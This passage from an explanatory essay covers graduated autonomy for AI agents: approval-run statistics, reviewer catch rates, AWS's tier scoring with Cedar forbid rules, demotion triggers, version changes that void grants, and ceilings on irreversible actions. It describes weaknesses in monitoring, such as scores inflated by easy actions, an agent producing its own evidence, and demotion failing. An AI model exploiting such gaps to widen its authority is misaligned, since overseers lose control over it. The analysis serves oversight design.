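| 0.5% | None; shown for comparison | 598 | 3,807 |

The last column assumes an agent whose true failure rate equals the tolerated one. A better agent gets there sooner.

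Another 13 of the 33 classes never qualify, no matter how long the clean run lasts. They cover running code fetched from the internet, reading credentials, changing secrets, running destructive commands, deploying software, changing access rights, editing the configuration of automated builds, triggering workflows, managing webhooks (automatic messages to other systems), deleting or transferring repositories, merging into protected branches, changing branch protection, and taking irreversible actions on a screen.

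The rule's 95% confidence applies to a single attempt, but the count can restart as often as necessary. An agent that fails 5% of the time will therefore eventually produce 59 clean approvals in a row, after 392 approvals on average. The ten-approval rule is far worse. By the same formula, an agent that fails 26% of the time would qualify after about 73 approvals on average, which is less than an hour of refunds at the invented shop.

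It is also easy to read too much into the bound. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions still produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. An operator who applies the test separately to 100 classes could wrongly promote about five if every class has a failure rate exactly at the limit.

Taneja and Weber sell the product that uses this kind of record. They acknowledge that the product still applies the same threshold of ten to every class that can qualify, so the table is a proposal that nobody has tested in use.

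### Better evidence than an approval

An approval shows only that the reviewer didn't object. Taneja and Weber concede that a clean run of approvals may be evidence about the reviewer instead of the agent, and that promotion then removes the reviewer. The problem is most serious when the reviewer is inattentive. A careful reviewer rejects bad proposals, and each rejection restarts the count, so a long clean run under careful review is some evidence about the agent.

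The size of the problem depends on the share of bad proposals the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches all of them, 59 clean approvals imply a failure rate below 5%. If the reviewer catches 60%, that upper limit rises to about 8%, and at the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's tester study, it rises to 36%. At 13.6%, an agent that made only dangerous proposals would still have a 23% chance of ten approvals in a row, if the reviewer's decisions were independent.

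A trial with careful reviewers would be much better evidence. The shop could have them spend five minutes on each larger refund and reach a verdict before seeing the agent's proposal. They would judge every proposal, including those an ordinary approver would have refused, so the result would estimate how often the agent's own proposals are wrong.

The shop should set the number of cases in advance and allow for a few faults. If reviewers judge 1,000 proposals and find no more than 12 wrong, the shop can rule out a failure rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence. An agent that gets 1% wrong would pass this test about 79% of the time, but would have only a 22% chance of producing 149 refunds without a fault on its first attempt. If reviewers catch only 80% of planted errors, the test can only rule out a failure rate of 2.5% or more.

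An agent shouldn't produce the evidence used to widen its own autonomy. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that test results and error rates often come from the same session that would gain authority. They accept such evidence as a sign of reliability, but a security guarantee needs something the agent can't control, such as an independent evaluator or a person's signature. A good record on ordinary work also doesn't show that the agent resists attacks, so the trial should include planted instructions and false claims from testers paid to try to get money out of the agent.

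*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds a test for reviewers. Before granting an agent more autonomy, the shop can ask them to predict what an action will affect and explain how they would reverse it. Reviewers who can't do this are unlikely to recognise a fault once the agent acts alone.

### Promotion as a change in enforced policy

Moving an agent to a higher rung has little effect if only a document changes. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes how to connect the decision to promote an agent to the software that blocks its actions. It is a vendor design built from AWS's own products, and it includes no results from use.

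A scoring engine rates each agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each. The score places the agent in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2 | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with people reviewing anomalies |
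| T4 | 91–100 | Anything, with audit afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1. To move up, it has to keep its score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole window. An agent therefore enters T3 at 76 but doesn't leave until its score falls to 71, which stops it from switching tiers over small changes in score.

A gateway outside the agent enforces the agent's tier with rules written in Cedar, a policy language in which one "forbid" rule overrides any number of permissions. During probation, a forbid rule blocks tools that write, execute or delete. Promotion removes that rule and demotion restores it. The gateway also hides tools that the tier forbids. Because the software looks up the current tier at every call, a demotion can take effect at the next call.

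Enforcement is the strongest part of the design. The scoring is weaker. It covers the whole agent, so good results on easy actions can earn the agent autonomy on harder ones. If each refund involves four other calls, a window of 50 actions contains only ten refunds, which brings back the problem with ten approvals. The weights would also let an agent with an accuracy of 20 out of 100 and perfect marks elsewhere score 80, enough for T3. AWS sets a separate minimum for safety, but a refund the shop doesn't owe may not break any safety rule. The shop would do better to keep a separate record and forbid rule for each action class.

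Demotion in this design also depends on the software restoring the forbid rule. If that fails, the agent keeps its autonomy. A permission that expires unless someone renews it is safer, because a failed renewal reduces the agent's authority.

### When to withdraw autonomy

Demotion should be faster than promotion, because withdrawing autonomy too early usually takes up some staff time, while withdrawing it too late lets losses continue. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a separate autonomy level for each of an agent's skills. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but demotion is automatic when a skill's quality drops. AWS demotes an agent when its safety score falls below the minimum or the software detects an injected instruction. It also caps the score according to the share of proposals people reject, so a 30% rejection rate limits it to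 70.

The shop should set its conditions for withdrawing autonomy before granting it, while nobody is under pressure to defend the agent. One confirmed payment to a stranger's card should be enough, because it means the allow-list has failed. For ordinary errors, the shop could withdraw autonomy after three wrong refunds among the last 50 reviewed. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong would reach that threshold in about 1.4% of sets of 50, and one that gets 10% wrong would reach it in 89%.

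The shop also has to decide what happens when it demotes the agent. It could go back to approving the 15 larger refunds, which would take 75 minutes a day. It couldn't realistically do the same for the 2,000 ordinary refunds, because careful review would take 167 hours a day, so demotion there has to mean tighter limits. The agent might pay only refunds under $50 for goods that a warehouse scan shows have come back, while the rest wait. The new limits should also apply to refunds already in the queue.

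### Changes that end a grant

A record covers one version of an agent doing one kind of work, so a change of model, prompt or tool can make the record out of date. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change to watch for. The examples here apply them to the refund desk.

| What changes | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The shop switches to a new model | Measure the agent again |
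| Tools or access | The agent gains a gift-card tool | Work out again what it can do, and limit the new access |
| Delegation | A sub-agent starts handling returns | Give it only the authority its task needs |
| Stage of the task | The agent moves from drafting emails to sending them | Require a separate grant |
| Trust in the inputs | The agent saves a customer's claim as a standing rule | Restrict what it can save |
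| Enforcement | Someone edits the gateway or the rollback procedure | Stop until someone outside the agent's control has approved the change |

The fourth is easy to miss because the agent itself stays the same, while the consequences of its next action do not.

In Zhang and Zhang's scheme, each grant of autonomy lists in advance the kinds of change that leave it valid, and any other change suspends it before the agent's next action. Cancelling the grant after every small edit would interrupt useful work needlessly, while monitoring only the list of tools would miss a switch to a new AI model. The scheme is a formal model, and Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often real changes make an old grant unsafe.

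Full re-qualification can take longer than a version stays in use. At 15 refunds a day, the trial of 1,000 proposals takes 67 days, so a shop that changes its model every two months would never finish one. The shop can save time by running each new version on refunds that reviewers have already judged. In AWS's design, every change to a prompt, configuration or tool definition triggers a similar test, and a single unauthorised call in a simulated attack blocks the release. Old cases can't include newer kinds of fraud, so reviewers still need to check the first live refunds carefully.

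An unannounced change by the model's provider wouldn't trigger that test. AWS adds a small number of synthetic cases with known correct behaviour to live traffic, which could reveal such a change.

An expiry date protects against changes that nobody notices. The shop could let the grant for larger refunds lapse after 90 days unless the person responsible renews it on fresh evidence. Customers, fraudsters and staff change in that time, even if the agent doesn't. Shajari argues that an agent's authority should rest on current evidence and operating conditions, and notes that the problem is worse for agents that learn while in use. To keep renewal from becoming another routine approval, the form should require the latest error count and the date of the last recovery drill.

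### Earned or fixed limits

People disagree about whether an agent with a good enough record should ever be allowed to take the most serious actions without approval. In the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, agents rise from "Intern" to "Principal" by meeting criteria at each level, and are automatically demoted after a significant incident at the top level. Other writers base the limit on what an action can do, regardless of the agent's record.

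The best argument for earned autonomy is that categories ignore differences between agents. Of two agents with the same refund tool, one may get 0.1% of refunds wrong and the other 10%, and only their track records can distinguish them. Letting agents earn more freedom may also protect the controls, since people tend to turn off controls that prompt them endlessly. The framework's supporting case is an unnamed healthcare IT team that approved more than 95% of its agent's recommendations unchanged over a month. This shows that the team found the process workable, but it doesn't show that the approvals were right.

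The main argument on the other side is that a record measures how often an agent errs, while the damage from one error depends on the action. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. Ghanem writes that reversibility "converts an error into a cost". Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems that ExxonMobil keeps one level below what they could technically do. One repairs gaps in drilling data, where a bad repair could corrupt other systems. The other only advises oilfield engineers, partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well.

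Earned autonomy is hardest to justify when errors are rare but ruinous. Suppose an agent deletes 20 old customer accounts a day, and one deletion in 10,000 destroys the order database, at a cost of $500,000. The agent has a 90% chance of completing its first 50 days, or 1,000 deletions, without this error. Showing with 95% confidence that the error is rarer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean deletions, or just over four years. That error rate would still be too high, because it costs an average of $50 per deletion, 30 times the cost of a five-minute review. If reviewers catch half of these errors, the calculation that gave 2% for refunds gives a tolerable error rate of about one in 150,000, which would take about 61 years to demonstrate.

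An agent's good local record should not exempt it from approval for irreversible actions with wide effects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends that these actions always require approval.

The same error exposes a weakness in fixed limits, though. If deletions always need approval, a person has to review 9,999 harmless ones for every ruinous one, and the evidence on approval suggests that many people would stop checking before the ruinous one appeared. Fixed limits also depend on someone classifying the action correctly, and the disputed labels in Waghmare and Sufi's registry show how uncertain classification can be. If the shop had classed account deletion as a routine change, a fixed rule would have let the agent do it alone from the first day.

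Approval isn't always possible either. Ghanem points out that when an action has to happen faster than a competent person can review it, the choice is between bounded autonomy and not automating it.

Few of these writers hold either position in its pure form. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks on the strength of a certificate or reputation score, and would make permissions depend on risk where the stakes are high. Taneja and Weber let 20 classes earn autonomy and exclude 13. Zhang and Zhang give the clearest way to combine the two. The user sets a ceiling when granting authority, and evidence can widen what the agent may do beneath it but never raise it. If *B* is the set of effects the ceiling allows and *P* the set the system proposes to allow now, the agent gets only the effects in both:

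active authority = P ∩ B

There is a proof that a monitor can keep an agent's effects under a set ceiling however the agent changes, provided that every action goes through the monitor, the monitor judges each action's effects correctly, any sub-agents are held to the same ceiling and the agent can't alter the monitor. People still have to choose the ceiling, and one set too high gives no protection.

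That ceiling should depend on how serious an error would be and how easily it could be reversed, but the operator can change both. If the shop replaces deletion with a step that hides an account for 30 days, and keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, it can repair even the worst error. A successful recovery drill, unlike a clean record, would then justify a higher ceiling. Zheng and colleagues similarly allow a system more autonomy as its checks and rollback improve, and less if conditions change. At the refund desk, a successful trial can therefore allow the agent to issue refunds of $150 to $300 without per-action approval, but permanent deletion stays off its allow-list however well it performs.
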